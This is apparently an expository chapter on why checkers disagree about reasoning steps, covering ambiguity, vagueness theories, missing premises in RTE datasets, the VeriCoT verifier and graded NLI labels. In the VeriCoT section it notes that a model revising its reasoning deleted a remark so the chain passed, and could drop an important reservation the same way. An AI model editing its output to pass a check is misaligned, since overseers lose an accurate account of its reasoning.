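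The crowd workers in AmbiEnt accepted 96.7% of the true readings, and on average 93.7% of workers accepted all the true readings of a sentence. But they only had to recognise readings that the researchers had supplied. They also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, although some of those were close enough to the original sentence to be fair paraphrases.

People are much worse at noticing ambiguity when nobody shows them the alternatives. *Ambiguity detection and mental models of discourse* (2024) describes research in which people read naturalistic descriptions that could fit more than one arrangement of objects or people. They often missed the ambiguity when the text fit the situation they had already pictured. Laursen (2024), in a doctoral thesis, found that changing the questions significantly raised detection, and that older readers did as well as younger ones. If the questions matter,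 a fixed limit on what readers can notice can't explain all the failures.

Checkers may fail to report ambiguity even when the form has an "ambiguous" box. In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, Poesio and Artstein (2005) let untrained annotators mark a referring expression as ambiguous, and the annotators found this very hard. Trained annotators also overlook readings, as the additions to the students' work on AmbiEnt show. A checker who accepts a step without comment may therefore have considered only one reading of it. A developer should preferably show checkers the possible readings and ask about each, if someone or something can find them.

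### Programs that look for ambiguity

In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the readings of AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences and label each one. Crowd workers judged its answers correct for 32% of pairs, compared with 90% for the linguists' rewrites. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it accepted that the sentence may have either meaning, that it can only have the first, and that it can only have the second.

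Later research has turned the substitution test into a calculation. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, have a program list the ambiguous phrases in a text x, write clarifications c for each phrase, and answer the question under each combination of clarifications. With Y for the answer and C for the choice of clarifications,

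H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, c)].

The left side is the overall entropy of the answers, the middle term is the part due to ambiguity, and the last term is the average entropy that remains once the text is clear. Suppose a program answers "entailment" and "neutral" half the time each, so the total is 1 bit. If one reading always produces "entailment" and the other always produces "neutral", no entropy remains after clarification, and ambiguity explains the whole bit. If the program is still evenly split under each reading, ambiguity explains none of it. The method then divides the middle term among the phrases, so a writer can see which one to fix.

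On AmbiEnt, using the small model GPT-5.4 mini, this method scored a randomly chosen ambiguous pair higher than an unambiguous one about 78% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the other methods compared reached 49% to 59%. But the method relies on a program to propose the readings. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a program that rephrases a question may keep only one reading and so remove the ambiguity it was meant to detect. They instead make small mechanical changes, such as swapping in a synonym, and check whether the answers become unstable. With models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, this approach scored 50% to 79% on the same measure.

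Asking a model directly can understate what it has registered. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that four models of about 7 billion parameters were unreliable when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. For two of them, the researchers also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, which could tell ambiguous from unambiguous variants of the telescope sentence with an accuracy of 90% or more. (All the variants came from one sentence, so this may not carry over to others.)

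Larger models do well when the task specifies what to look for. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), models received a list of possible ambiguity types and had to find exactly three planted ambiguities in each business task. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the types with a precision of 0.956 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with 0.922. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort reached a balanced accuracy of 0.942 on words like "this" whose reference is unclear. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.894 at about a twenty-fifth of the cost.

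Models are less likely to point out ambiguity when nobody mentions it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 received ambiguous requests without a warning. They tended to answer immediately and often assumed the wrong meaning. Human readers are similar, so a developer who wants either people or models to look for second readings has to ask them to.

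Asking about every step will also produce false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran a small classifier on 200 political claims that fact-checkers had examined. It flagged 88.8% of the claims that the fact-checkers had described as ambiguous, but those made up only 12.4% of everything it flagged. Some of the other flagged claims were also ambiguous, though the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned it. In one, "on his very first day in office" could be when a politician said he would require schools to allow guns, or when he would require it. At the same rate, people checking the steps would have to look through about eight flagged steps to find one ambiguity that a fact-checker would have mentioned.

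## Vague words and borderline cases

Checkers can disagree about a step that contains no ambiguity. Suppose the premise is that ten people were waiting at the gate, and the conclusion is that a crowd was at the gate. Two checkers may take "crowd" in the same sense, know how many people were there, and still give different verdicts, because ten people are a borderline case of a crowd. A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases.

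### Why listing the readings doesn't help

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* contrasts vagueness with ambiguity. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean anyone's offspring or only young offspring. A writer can resolve the ambiguity by saying which she meant. But if she meant young offspring, some teenagers are still borderline cases, and she can't make the word mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, a writer can specify "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", but some of those men were still borderline tall by that standard.

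A writer can still announce a special definition. If a prover defines a crowd as ten or more people, the step about the gate becomes valid. But its conclusion then means only that at least ten people were there, and later steps can't rely on anything else that "crowd" ordinarily suggests.

More information settles some borderline cases. People may be unable to tell by looking whether a boy is obese, but his body mass index may settle it. The encyclopedia calls a case an absolute borderline case if no possible inquiry would settle it. Ten people at a gate are probably such a case, since the checkers already know the only relevant number.

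For one pair from an NLI dataset, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found two peaks of ratings, depending on whether readers took swatting to be necessarily forceful. The peaks could reflect two senses of "swat", but vagueness can also produce them. A reader who needs little force to call an action forceful counts every swat as forceful and moves the slider to the right, while one who requires more force allows for gentle swats and leaves it near the middle.

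The second pair comes from the first RTE challenge. The premise is that the White House failed to act on the domestic threat from al Qaida before September 11, 2001, and the hypothesis is that it ignored the threat. The official label is "true", but Zaenen and colleagues argue that neither sentence entails the other. In their view, both sentences imply that the White House did not act, but the two writers put a different spin on that fact.

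"Ignore" may be slightly ambiguous between failing to notice something and choosing to disregard it. Suppose the writer meant the second, and officials read the warnings, held one meeting and ordered nothing. Some checkers will say the officials disregarded the threat, and others will say they didn't, because they held a meeting about it. The checkers now disagree about how little attention counts as ignoring, and listing more meanings of the word won't resolve that.

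### Three tests for a step with a vague word

A premise P strictly entails a hypothesis H if H is true in every situation in which P is true, or S(P) ⊆ S(H). With a vague word such as "crowd", these sets of situations depend on how many people count as a crowd. Let Sₖ(P) and Sₖ(H) be the sets of situations in which P and H are true if a crowd needs at least k people. For any given k, the test is whether Sₖ(P) ⊆ Sₖ(H). Three philosophical accounts of vagueness disagree about which k to use, or whether to use the same k for both sentences.

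On the **epistemic view**, "crowd" has a sharp boundary that nobody knows. There is one correct k, and the step is valid exactly when Sₖ(P) ⊆ Sₖ(H) for that k. The step about the gate is therefore valid if the boundary is at ten or below and invalid if it is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes Timothy Williamson's version, in which speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary. But nobody knows all of speakers' dispositions to use the word, or how those dispositions determine the boundary. A majority of checkers could therefore be wrong about whether the step is valid.

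Williamson also explains why even a correct verdict may not be knowledge. One can know that a group is a crowd only if a very slightly different group is also a crowd. Someone who applies the word to a group exactly at the boundary is therefore right only by luck. Critics usually object that the view leaves more unexplained, because nobody could recognise the right function without already knowing the boundaries it should produce.

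**Supervaluationism.** On this account, usage leaves a range of acceptable boundaries and selects none of them. A sentence is true, or "super-true", if it is true on every acceptable way of sharpening the word, and false if it is false on every one. A step has to pass on all of them:

Sₖ(P) ⊆ Sₖ(H) for every acceptable k.

Suppose the acceptable boundaries run from nine to twelve. The step about the gate holds at nine and ten but fails at eleven and twelve, so it is invalid. Concluding instead that there was no crowd is also invalid, because that step fails at nine and ten. But "either there was a crowd or there wasn't" is true at every boundary, so an argument that considers these two cases separately can still be valid.

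**The strict-tolerant account.** Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, imagine someone who has to draw a sharp line as best he can and may then adjust his verdicts on cases close to it. They write a ∼ b when a and b are too similar for the difference to matter. Small differences add up, so a ∼ b and b ∼ c do not guarantee a ∼ c. If "P(a)" says that the word applies to a, then:

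- P(a) is strictly true if the word applies, by the line drawn, to every d with d ∼ a.
- P(a) is tolerantly true if it applies to at least one d with d ∼ a.
- "Not P(a)" is tolerantly true if P(a) is not strictly true, and strictly true if P(a) is not tolerantly true.

("Strictly true" concerns how clearly a word applies and is a different notion from strict entailment.) If the line is at eleven and a difference of one person doesn't matter, the definitions give these results:

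| People | By the line drawn | Strictly a crowd | Tolerantly a crowd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Crowd | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Crowd | No | Yes |
| 10 | Not a crowd | No | Yes |
| 9 | Not a crowd | No | No |

Groups of ten and eleven are the borderline cases, being tolerantly crowds and tolerantly not crowds. A step is valid if its conclusion is at least tolerantly true whenever its premises are all strictly true:

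Strict(P) ⊆ Tolerant(H).

Here Strict(P) is the set of situations in which P is strictly true, and Tolerant(H) is the set in which H is tolerantly true. Cobreros and colleagues define validity for logical forms, across all models, whereas this version holds the meaning of "crowd" fixed. The number of people at the gate is precise, so the premise is strictly true whenever it is tolerantly true. Ten people are tolerantly a crowd and also tolerantly not a crowd, so the step to either conclusion is valid.

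The accounts therefore interpret a split among annotators differently:

| Account | Is the step about the gate valid? | What a split means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | Yes or no, but nobody can know which | One side has made an error that no further checking will reveal |
| Supervaluationist | No | Annotators may decline to say whether ten people are a crowd, but those who accept the step are wrong |
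| Strict-tolerant | Yes, and so is the step to the opposite conclusion | Both sides have given an acceptable verdict |

On the supervaluationist view, an annotator can rightly abstain when asked "Was there a crowd?", because the question has no true answer here. If she is asked "Does it follow that there was a crowd?", the true answer is "no", because the conclusion is false on at least one acceptable boundary for "crowd". She should abstain from this second question only if she is unsure which boundaries are acceptable.

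The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument against treating both verdicts on a borderline case as simply acceptable. A professor who spells a word "judgment" loses no confidence on learning that "judgement" is also acceptable, but someone who believes that a ferry is seaworthy should lose confidence on learning that it is a borderline case. However, the encyclopedia also reports evidence from the philosopher Diana Raffman that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that nobody is obliged to treat a case as borderline.

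### How people judge borderline cases

Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches. The students judged four statements about each man, in random order, as "true", "false" or "can't tell". They nearly all agreed about the extremes, with 98.7% calling the tallest man tall and 1.3% calling the shortest man tall. They disagreed about the man of middle height, who was 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm).

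| Statement about the middle man | True | False | Can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He is tall. | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall. | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall. | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall. | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The wording of the question made a large difference. Nearly 45% rejected "he is tall", but only 25% accepted "he is not tall". A developer who treats rejecting a step's conclusion as the same as accepting its denial will therefore miscount how many checkers did each.

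Few students chose "can't tell", although on the epistemic view nobody can tell in such cases. Defenders of the view can reply that people are unaware of their ignorance, or that they dislike admitting it. A questionnaire study by Bonini and colleagues (1999), which Alxatib and Pelletier re-examine, gives some support to the second reply. Italian students gave an average of 178.3 cm as the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and other students gave an average of 167.2 cm as the greatest height at which it is false. Bonini and colleagues attributed the gap to caution, since people would rather withhold a word than misapply it. But cautious people should also reject "tall and not tall", and 45% of the line-up students accepted it.

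That result is also hard for supervaluationism to explain, because the statement is false wherever one draws the line. Alxatib and Pelletier, and later Cobreros and colleagues, propose that people prefer strong interpretations. On their account, people read "tall" and "not tall" strictly and reject both for the middle man. The combination can't be strictly true of anyone, so they read it tolerantly, as a description of a borderline case. Of the students who accepted the combination, 32% rejected both of its parts, which fits this explanation, but 56% called one part true and the other false, which doesn't.

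In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) used a seven-point scale instead of three answers. He showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student rated the same sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), but different students could get different sentences. One of the sentences was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square."

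Average agreement was just above 2 for the nearest and farthest pairs and peaked at 4.1 for the third-farthest. Averaging across students hid stronger agreement, because they disagreed about which pair was the borderline one. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. About half the students (76) gave ratings that rose once and then fell, while only 14 answered 1 throughout, as someone who rejects every contradiction would.

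Ripley also tested whether the students were giving "near" two different references. Some saw a shorter sentence, "The circle both is and isn't near the square", in which "near" occurs only once. A single occurrence of an ambiguous or context-dependent word normally has to keep one reference. In "Mona sees you, and Louie does too", for example, both see the same person. If the students had been switching references, they should have agreed less with the shorter sentence, but there was no significant difference. Ripley leaves open the possibility that they still judged the two halves separately and changed their standard in between.

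People seem less willing to accept contradictions about cases they only read about. Cobreros and colleagues discuss an experiment by Serchuk and colleagues, who described a woman, Susan, as somewhere between clearly rich and clearly non-rich women. More than 55% of participants judged "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" false, and about 19% judged it true. Participants chose from six possible answers, so these figures are hard to compare with the others. Still, step checkers also work from written descriptions, so this result may better predict their behaviour.

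In the same experiment, 39% of participants judged "Either Susan is rich or Susan is not rich" false. That sentence is true under both the epistemic view and supervaluationism. If checkers react similarly, many will reject a proof that begins by dividing a vague question into two cases, even though the division is valid in classical logic.

Participants in these experiments judged whether a word applies, not whether a conclusion follows. They would probably split similarly over whether a premise giving the middle man's height entails that he is tall, but none of the experiments tested this. The results also don't show why an individual gives a particular verdict. In *Vague judgment*, Égré models such verdicts as the result of a noisy impression of a magnitude and a personal criterion for applying the word. Noise could make one checker answer differently on different days, while disagreement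 caused by different criteria would persist.

### A run of acceptable steps

Suppose thirty people at a gate are a crowd, and they leave one at a time. After each departure, it seems acceptable to infer that those who remain are still a crowd, since one person hardly makes the difference between a crowd and something less. But 29 of these inferences lead to the conclusion that one person is a crowd. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap".

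On the epistemic view, exactly one step is faulty, but nobody can identify it. On supervaluationism, each possible boundary makes exactly one step fail, and a different boundary makes a different step fail. If the possible boundaries run from nine to twelve, the steps that begin with twelve, eleven, ten and nine people each fail for one of them, so all four steps are invalid. On either account, a checker who accepted all 29 steps would have made at least one mistake, even though they had no rule for where to stop.

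Cobreros and colleagues instead accept every step but deny that the steps can be chained indefinitely. Unlike strict entailment, their account holds each step's conclusion to a lower standard than its premise. If twelve people are strictly a crowd, eleven are tolerantly a crowd. But eleven are not strictly a crowd, so that conclusion can't serve as a premise for the next step. One can still safely move two small differences from a strictly true premise, here from twelve people to ten, but not three.

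A checker can apply this idea by asking whether a vague word clearly applies each time a conclusion containing it becomes a premise. That would stop the argument about the gate well before the last person. Checkers would still have no agreed stopping point, because "clearly a crowd" has borderline cases of its own. Supervaluationists face the same problem, since the range of acceptable boundaries has no obvious first or last member. Cobreros and colleagues avoid it by treating "too similar to matter" as a precise relation.

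## How much unstated knowledge a checker may supply

Checkers can also disagree about a step with no ambiguous or vague words if it depends on a fact the writer left out. The first RTE challenge was inconsistent about which facts readers could add, as Zaenen and colleagues show with two pairs from its development set. In one, the premise mentions cows with BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease", and the hypothesis is that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease. The official label is "true", so readers had to know what BSE stands for. In the other, the premise mentions the "Teen Spirit" coda of Kurt Cobain, leader of the band Nirvana, and the hypothesis is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana. The official label is "false", so readers were not supposed to know that people often shorten the song's title.

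A missing premise M is an unstated claim that would make the inference strictly valid if someone added it:

S(P) ∩ S(M) ⊆ S(H).

In the first pair, M is the claim that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy. In later challenges, annotators could assume common knowledge. The examples they were given, which Poliak reproduces, were that a company has a CEO, a country's capital lies in that country, and a state's prime minister is one of its citizens. Nearly everyone knows these facts, so the examples don't help an annotator decide whether to assume a fact that only some people know.

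### A second look at 150 accepted inferences

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *Improving the precision of natural textual entailment problem datasets*, measured how often accepted inferences depend on missing premises. They randomly drew 150 pairs labelled "yes" in the development set of the third RTE challenge, and three experts in logic or linguistics judged each pair again. Each expert, including the two researchers, judged 30 pairs. The experts were told to watch for missing premises. Those who answered "yes" could list any premise they had relied on, and those who answered "no" could give a reason. One expert skipped a pair, which left 449 judgments.

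| Expert's answer | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, with nothing missing | 223 | 50% |
| Yes, with a missing premise | 146 | 33% |
| No, with a reason | 47 | 10% |
| No, without a reason | 33 | 7% |

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis count every answer except the plain "yes" as doubtful, which covers 226 of the 449 answers, or about half. On 48% of the pairs, the three experts were either all certain or all doubtful. If each had doubted half the pairs at random, the figure would be about 25%.

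The researchers then gave each pair a final verdict. They accepted 44 pairs as they stood (reported as 30%), accepted 64 with an added premise (42%), and rejected 42 (28%). The share accepted outright is much lower than the share of plain "yes" answers, because the researchers often sided with a single expert who spotted a gap that the other two missed. One checker's list of missing premises is therefore likely to be incomplete.

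The 28% is the share of pairs that failed when experts looked for gaps and two researchers decided which gaps were serious. It is not an error rate by the challenge's standard, which accepted very probable inferences. The researchers suspect that annotators try to use "yes" and "no" about equally often. If so, their experts may have found extra faults because every pair in the sample was officially a "yes".

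### "Yes, if" and "no, because"

In one pair, the premise describes Philip Morris as the company that makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis is that Philip Morris owns the Marlboro brand. Two experts answered yes, provided that making a product implies owning the brand, and the third answered no because it does not. All three found the same missing premise and disagreed only about whether a reader may add it.

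Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis therefore think that the distinction between certain and doubtful answers is more informative than the one between "yes" and "no". Fleiss's kappa was 0.21 when they grouped the answers as yes or no, and 0.33 when they grouped them as certain or doubtful. In the Philip Morris pair, a two-to-one split becomes unanimous doubt, which is one reason for the rise. But the overall rise has another cause. The totals in the table above give the chance agreement, which together with kappa gives the observed agreement.

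| Grouping | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 76.9% | 70.7% | 0.21 |
| Certain or doubtful | 66.5% | 50.0% | 0.33 |

So the experts agreed less often under the second grouping, which removes disputes between "yes, if" and "no, because" but creates new ones between "yes" and "yes, if". Kappa still rose because the agreement expected by chance fell even more: 82% of the answers are "yes", whereas the certain and doubtful answers divide almost evenly. Relative to chance, the experts agree more about which answers are doubtful than about the verdicts, but a kappa of 0.33 is still low.

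The final verdicts show how unsettled the line between "yes, if" and "no, because" is. An earlier version of the study, *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems* (2018), prints all 150. The Philip Morris pair ended up as a "no", although two of its three experts had said "yes, if". Other pairs with similar gaps received opposite verdicts:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Final verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
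| An official said she would visit a laboratory. | She visits the laboratory. | Yes, if she carried out her intention |
| A vote is slated for October 30. | The vote will take place on October 30. | No, because what is slated may not happen |
| Opponents of seal hunting say it endangers the species. | Hunting endangers seal species. | Yes, if the opponents are right |
| The White House made plain that President Clinton considered industrial espionage a threat. | President Clinton thinks it is a threat. | No, because the White House may not be candid |

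The paper says the largest source of wrong labels was mistaking a claim for a fact, with 12 of 42 pairs. But seven of those 12 have the final verdict "yes" with a missing premise, so they are not among the 42. Even researchers who set out to record missing premises had trouble separating such pairs from wrong labels.

### Four policies for one step

A developer could reduce such disagreement by telling checkers what unstated knowledge they may use. Suppose the premise is "In 2005 a firm from Tauranga bought the company" and the conclusion is "In 2005 someone sold the company to a New Zealand firm." The verdict depends on whether checkers may use the fact that Tauranga is in New Zealand.

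| The checker may supply | What she adds here | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing | Reject |
| Word meanings only | Whatever one party buys, another sells. | Reject, because no word's meaning places Tauranga in New Zealand |
| Common knowledge | The same, and perhaps that Tauranga is in New Zealand | Accept if she counts the location as common knowledge |
| Anything, if she writes it down | Both claims, in writing | Accept, provided both claims are true |

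A checker who may supply no unstated knowledge can rely only on the logic of words like "and", "not" and "every". She would have to reject "Bill murdered John, so Bill killed John" and "Montreal is north of New York, so New York is south of Montreal." Checkers would probably agree more often under this policy, but mainly because they would reject almost every inference in ordinary prose. A writer could satisfy them only by spelling out the meanings of common words.

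A rule that lets the checker supply only word meanings is hard to apply, because word meanings shade into facts about the world. Zaenen and colleagues treat the step from "murdered" to "killed" as a matter of meaning. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis reply that someone with little legal background may not know exactly how the two are related. Their own classification of missing premises shows the same difficulty. They file "buying entails selling" under word meaning, but "a film-maker is a director" and "global warming is a change in global climate" under world knowledge. Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, uses the step from "a river floods" to "a river overflows its banks" as an example in an analysis of world knowledge, although a dictionary might define "flood" that way.

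**Common knowledge.** The objection to this policy is that people know different things. The Tauranga example comes from Korman and colleagues. Under their group-relative definition, the inference holds for New Zealanders but not for people in general, most of whom have never heard of the city. A developer who adopts this policy has to choose the group and find checkers who belong to it. The choice matters a great deal for a technical argument, because specialists may accept a step without noticing that it depends on something only they know.

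One policy is to let a checker supply any missing premise, provided it is written down. This is close to what Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis asked of their experts, and they argue that it frees people from guessing which facts they are supposed to ignore. But listing the premises doesn't show that they are acceptable, so someone still has to check them. In one of their pairs, a patient's parents consented on August 8 to doctors turning off his life support, and the hypothesis is that he died on August 8. The final verdict is "yes", with two missing premises. The first is that the doctors turned the machine off the same day. The second is that turning off life support always results in death, which is false, since some patients go on breathing unaided.

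The method is also slow. Each pair took several minutes of expert time, and collecting the judgments took nearly six months. But it is the only one of the four policies that records why a checker accepted a step, so a developer can look at a map if two checkers disagree about where Tauranga is.

### When everyone knows the conclusion

A checker who may use common knowledge runs into trouble if the conclusion is itself common knowledge. Let K stand for everything she may assume. If K includes H, then P and K together entail H whatever P is, and even "Lions are dangerous, so people first landed on the Moon in 1969" would pass. To prevent this, NIST's *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009) required the text and common knowledge to entail the hypothesis together, but never common knowledge alone:

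S(P) ∩ S(K) ⊆ S(H), but S(K) ⊈ S(H).

In NIST's example, the premise is that the recovery of an astronaut's capsule took place on the 30th anniversary of the first Moon landing. The hypothesis is that people first reached the Moon in 1969. The label is "unknown", although most readers know that the hypothesis is true. (A reader who also knows that the recovery took place in 1999 can work out the year from the premise.)

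Read literally, the second condition is too strict. Common knowledge entails every well-known fact, so under this condition no premise could entail one, not even a premise that states it outright. Letting the checker choose a few known facts instead, as long as they don't entail the hypothesis without the premise, is too lenient. In one of Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's pairs, the premise is that an atomic bomb exploded on Hiroshima in 1945, and the hypothesis is that one was dropped there that year. The checker could add "If an atomic bomb exploded on Hiroshima in 1945, one was dropped there that year." That sentence doesn't entail the hypothesis by itself, but she may believe it only because she already knows the hypothesis is true.

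A better test is whether someone who didn't know the conclusion would accept the added premise. One of the experts apparently judged the Hiroshima pair this way and rejected it, noting that bombs can explode without being dropped. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis think people often treat such pairs as fiction and set aside some, but not all, of what they know, so two annotators may set aside different facts. They suggest replacing proper names with generic ones. If "a city" replaced "Hiroshima", a checker could no longer rely on remembering what happened. But replacing a name can also remove facts that a step legitimately uses, such as the location of Tauranga.

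### Why a writer can't state everything

If unstated premises cause disagreement, a developer might require the prover to state all of them. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed that a reader can extend this demand forever. His dialogue begins with a step from Euclid's geometry:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
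- **Z:** The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, because he says he doesn't yet accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes C down as a further premise, and the Tortoise accepts it but then asks for D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Each new premise creates the need for another. Months later they have written down a thousand and one, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

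Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* gives the usual lesson that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. The reader eventually has to draw the conclusion, and adding another premise can't replace that step. A step checker therefore shouldn't ask for some missing premises. It can ask for "Tauranga is in New Zealand" because that adds a fact that might have been false, but Carroll's premise C only repeats that the step is valid, which the checker is supposed to judge.

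The distinction is less clear for many real gaps. Consider two ways of completing the Philip Morris step:

- If Philip Morris makes Marlboro, it owns the Marlboro brand.
- Any company that makes a product owns its brand.

The first sentence is a claim like C. It makes the step valid but gives no independent reason to accept the step. The second gives such a reason, and a checker can test it on other companies, but it is false because some companies make products under licence. Adding "usually" would make it more plausible, but the step would no longer be strictly valid. The experts may have split because those who said "yes, if" were willing to assume something that is usually true, while the one who said "no, because" wanted it to be true without exception.

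### How VeriCoT finds missing premises

Writing premises down takes less human effort if a program proposes them. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describe a system that does this for a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out on the way to an answer. VeriCoT handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
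2. A solver, a program that applies fixed logical rules, compares the formula with everything established so far. If the earlier formulas entail it, the step passes. If they contradict it, the step fails.
3. If neither is the case, the language model proposes missing premises, takes them from the question, a source document or common sense, and labels each with its origin.
4. The solver discards any premise that conflicts with what is already established, and tests whether the rest are enough to entail the step. If they aren't, the system reports the step as "ungrounded".

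A step also fails if the model can't translate it. *VeriCoT* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, compares the result to an entailment tree, but here a solver tests each join.

In the paper's main example, a child qualifies for a benefit if he is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. One step of the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 that year. Nothing in the text connects birth years with ages, so the system adds a common-sense premise:

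age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x),

where x is a person and y a year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

Writing out premises can expose errors that are easy to miss in prose, including one in the paper. Feng and colleagues state that if the step had said "Charlie is at most 15", the system would report a contradiction with this premise. There is no contradiction, because the premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, so he could be 15 or younger. To rule out those ages, the system would also need the premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one.

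Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three sets of questions. They measured how many chains of thought passed at every step and how often those chains reached the correct final answer.

| Questions | Correct answers overall | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Chains that passed without added premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
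| ProofWriter (invented facts and rules) | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 2.9% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 0.6% |

The last column shows how much the reasoning left unstated. Almost no chains of reasoning passed without added premises, and most failed even with them, including about five in six of the tax law chains that reached correct answers. Current models would probably translate more of the steps.

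Feng and colleagues say that passing strongly predicts a correct answer. The evidence is good on ProofWriter, where about 180 chains passed. On biomedicine and tax law, only about 86 and 56 chains passed, and the gains of 3 and 7 percentage points could be due to chance. A correct final answer also doesn't show that each added premise was true.

The researchers used a language model to judge the premises themselves. It rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the set of questions, and 77% to 81% necessary for the step. These figures don't show whether people would accept the premises. The "common sense" label is also too broad. In one biomedical example, it covers the claim that every therapeutic molecule of a certain kind weighs more than 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. Few people outside the field could judge that claim, so a developer would have to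 send it to a specialist.

When Feng and colleagues returned the errors to the model and let it revise its reasoning, more chains passed. On ProofWriter, the share that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while the share of passing chains with correct answers fell from 94.1% to 90.1%. In a tax-law example, the system couldn't translate a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and the chain passed after the model deleted it. The remark was unnecessary in that case, but a model could remove an important reservation in the same way, so a human checker should see what changed.

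The solver can prove that the formulas follow from the listed premises, but people still have to judge whether each formula means the same as the sentence it came from and whether the premises are true. If the system listed "Any company that makes a product owns its brand" as common sense, the Philip Morris step would pass, though the three experts could still disagree about that premise. But the developer could then ask a trademark lawyer about that specific claim.

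## Graded labels and distributions of labels

Suppose the prover repairs the Philip Morris step by adding that companies usually own the brands they make. The conclusion is then likely but not certain, and a developer might learn that the step has 70% support. That could mean that every reader thinks the conclusion is 70% likely, or that 70% of readers are certain it is true and 30% are certain it is false.

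If every reader is unsure, the prover should give more evidence that Philip Morris owns the brand. If readers are certain but disagree, they have probably understood the sentences differently or relied on different background knowledge, and rewriting the step may help more than adding evidence.

The average can't tell a developer which situation applies. Let q be the probability that one reader gives the conclusion, and q̄ the average over all readers. Then

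q̄(1 − q̄) = mean of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The first term on the right measures how unsure individual readers are, and the second measures how much they differ from one another. When the average answer is 70%, the left side is always 0.21. If everyone says 70%, the right side is 0.21 + 0. If readers are certain and split 70 to 30, it is 0 + 0.21. If half of them say 90% and half say 50%, it is 0.17 + 0.04.

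If readers all think a conclusion is 70% likely but reserve "entailment" for near-certainty, they will all choose "neutral", and their labels won't record the 70% estimate. If their thresholds for "entailment" differ, their labels will split even though they agree on the likelihood.

### Uncertain NLI

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the three labels with probabilities. Crowd workers used a slider to estimate how likely a hypothesis was, given the premise. They rated five pairs at a time so they could compare them, and the slider allowed finer distinctions near its ends, where people are most sensitive to small differences. The researchers averaged two or three ratings for each of 61,597 SNLI pairs.

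One premise was "A man is singing into a microphone." SNLI labels all five of these hypotheses neutral:

| Hypothesis | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| A man performs a song. | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84% |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6% |

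A developer who wants to know how strongly a premise supports a conclusion therefore learns little from the label "neutral". But the ratings are much less precise than they look. When Chen and colleagues collected three new ratings for each pair in their development set, the new averages correlated at only 0.70 with the old ones, and the two typically differed by about 28 percentage points (a mean squared difference of 0.076).

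A version of BERT, an early language model, had a correlation of 0.68 with the original averages, about the same as the new ratings had. But it still made errors that people would be unlikely to make. For example, it gave a 72% probability that a race car sitting in the pits is going fast, while the workers' average was almost zero.

### What a neutral label or a middle rating can hide

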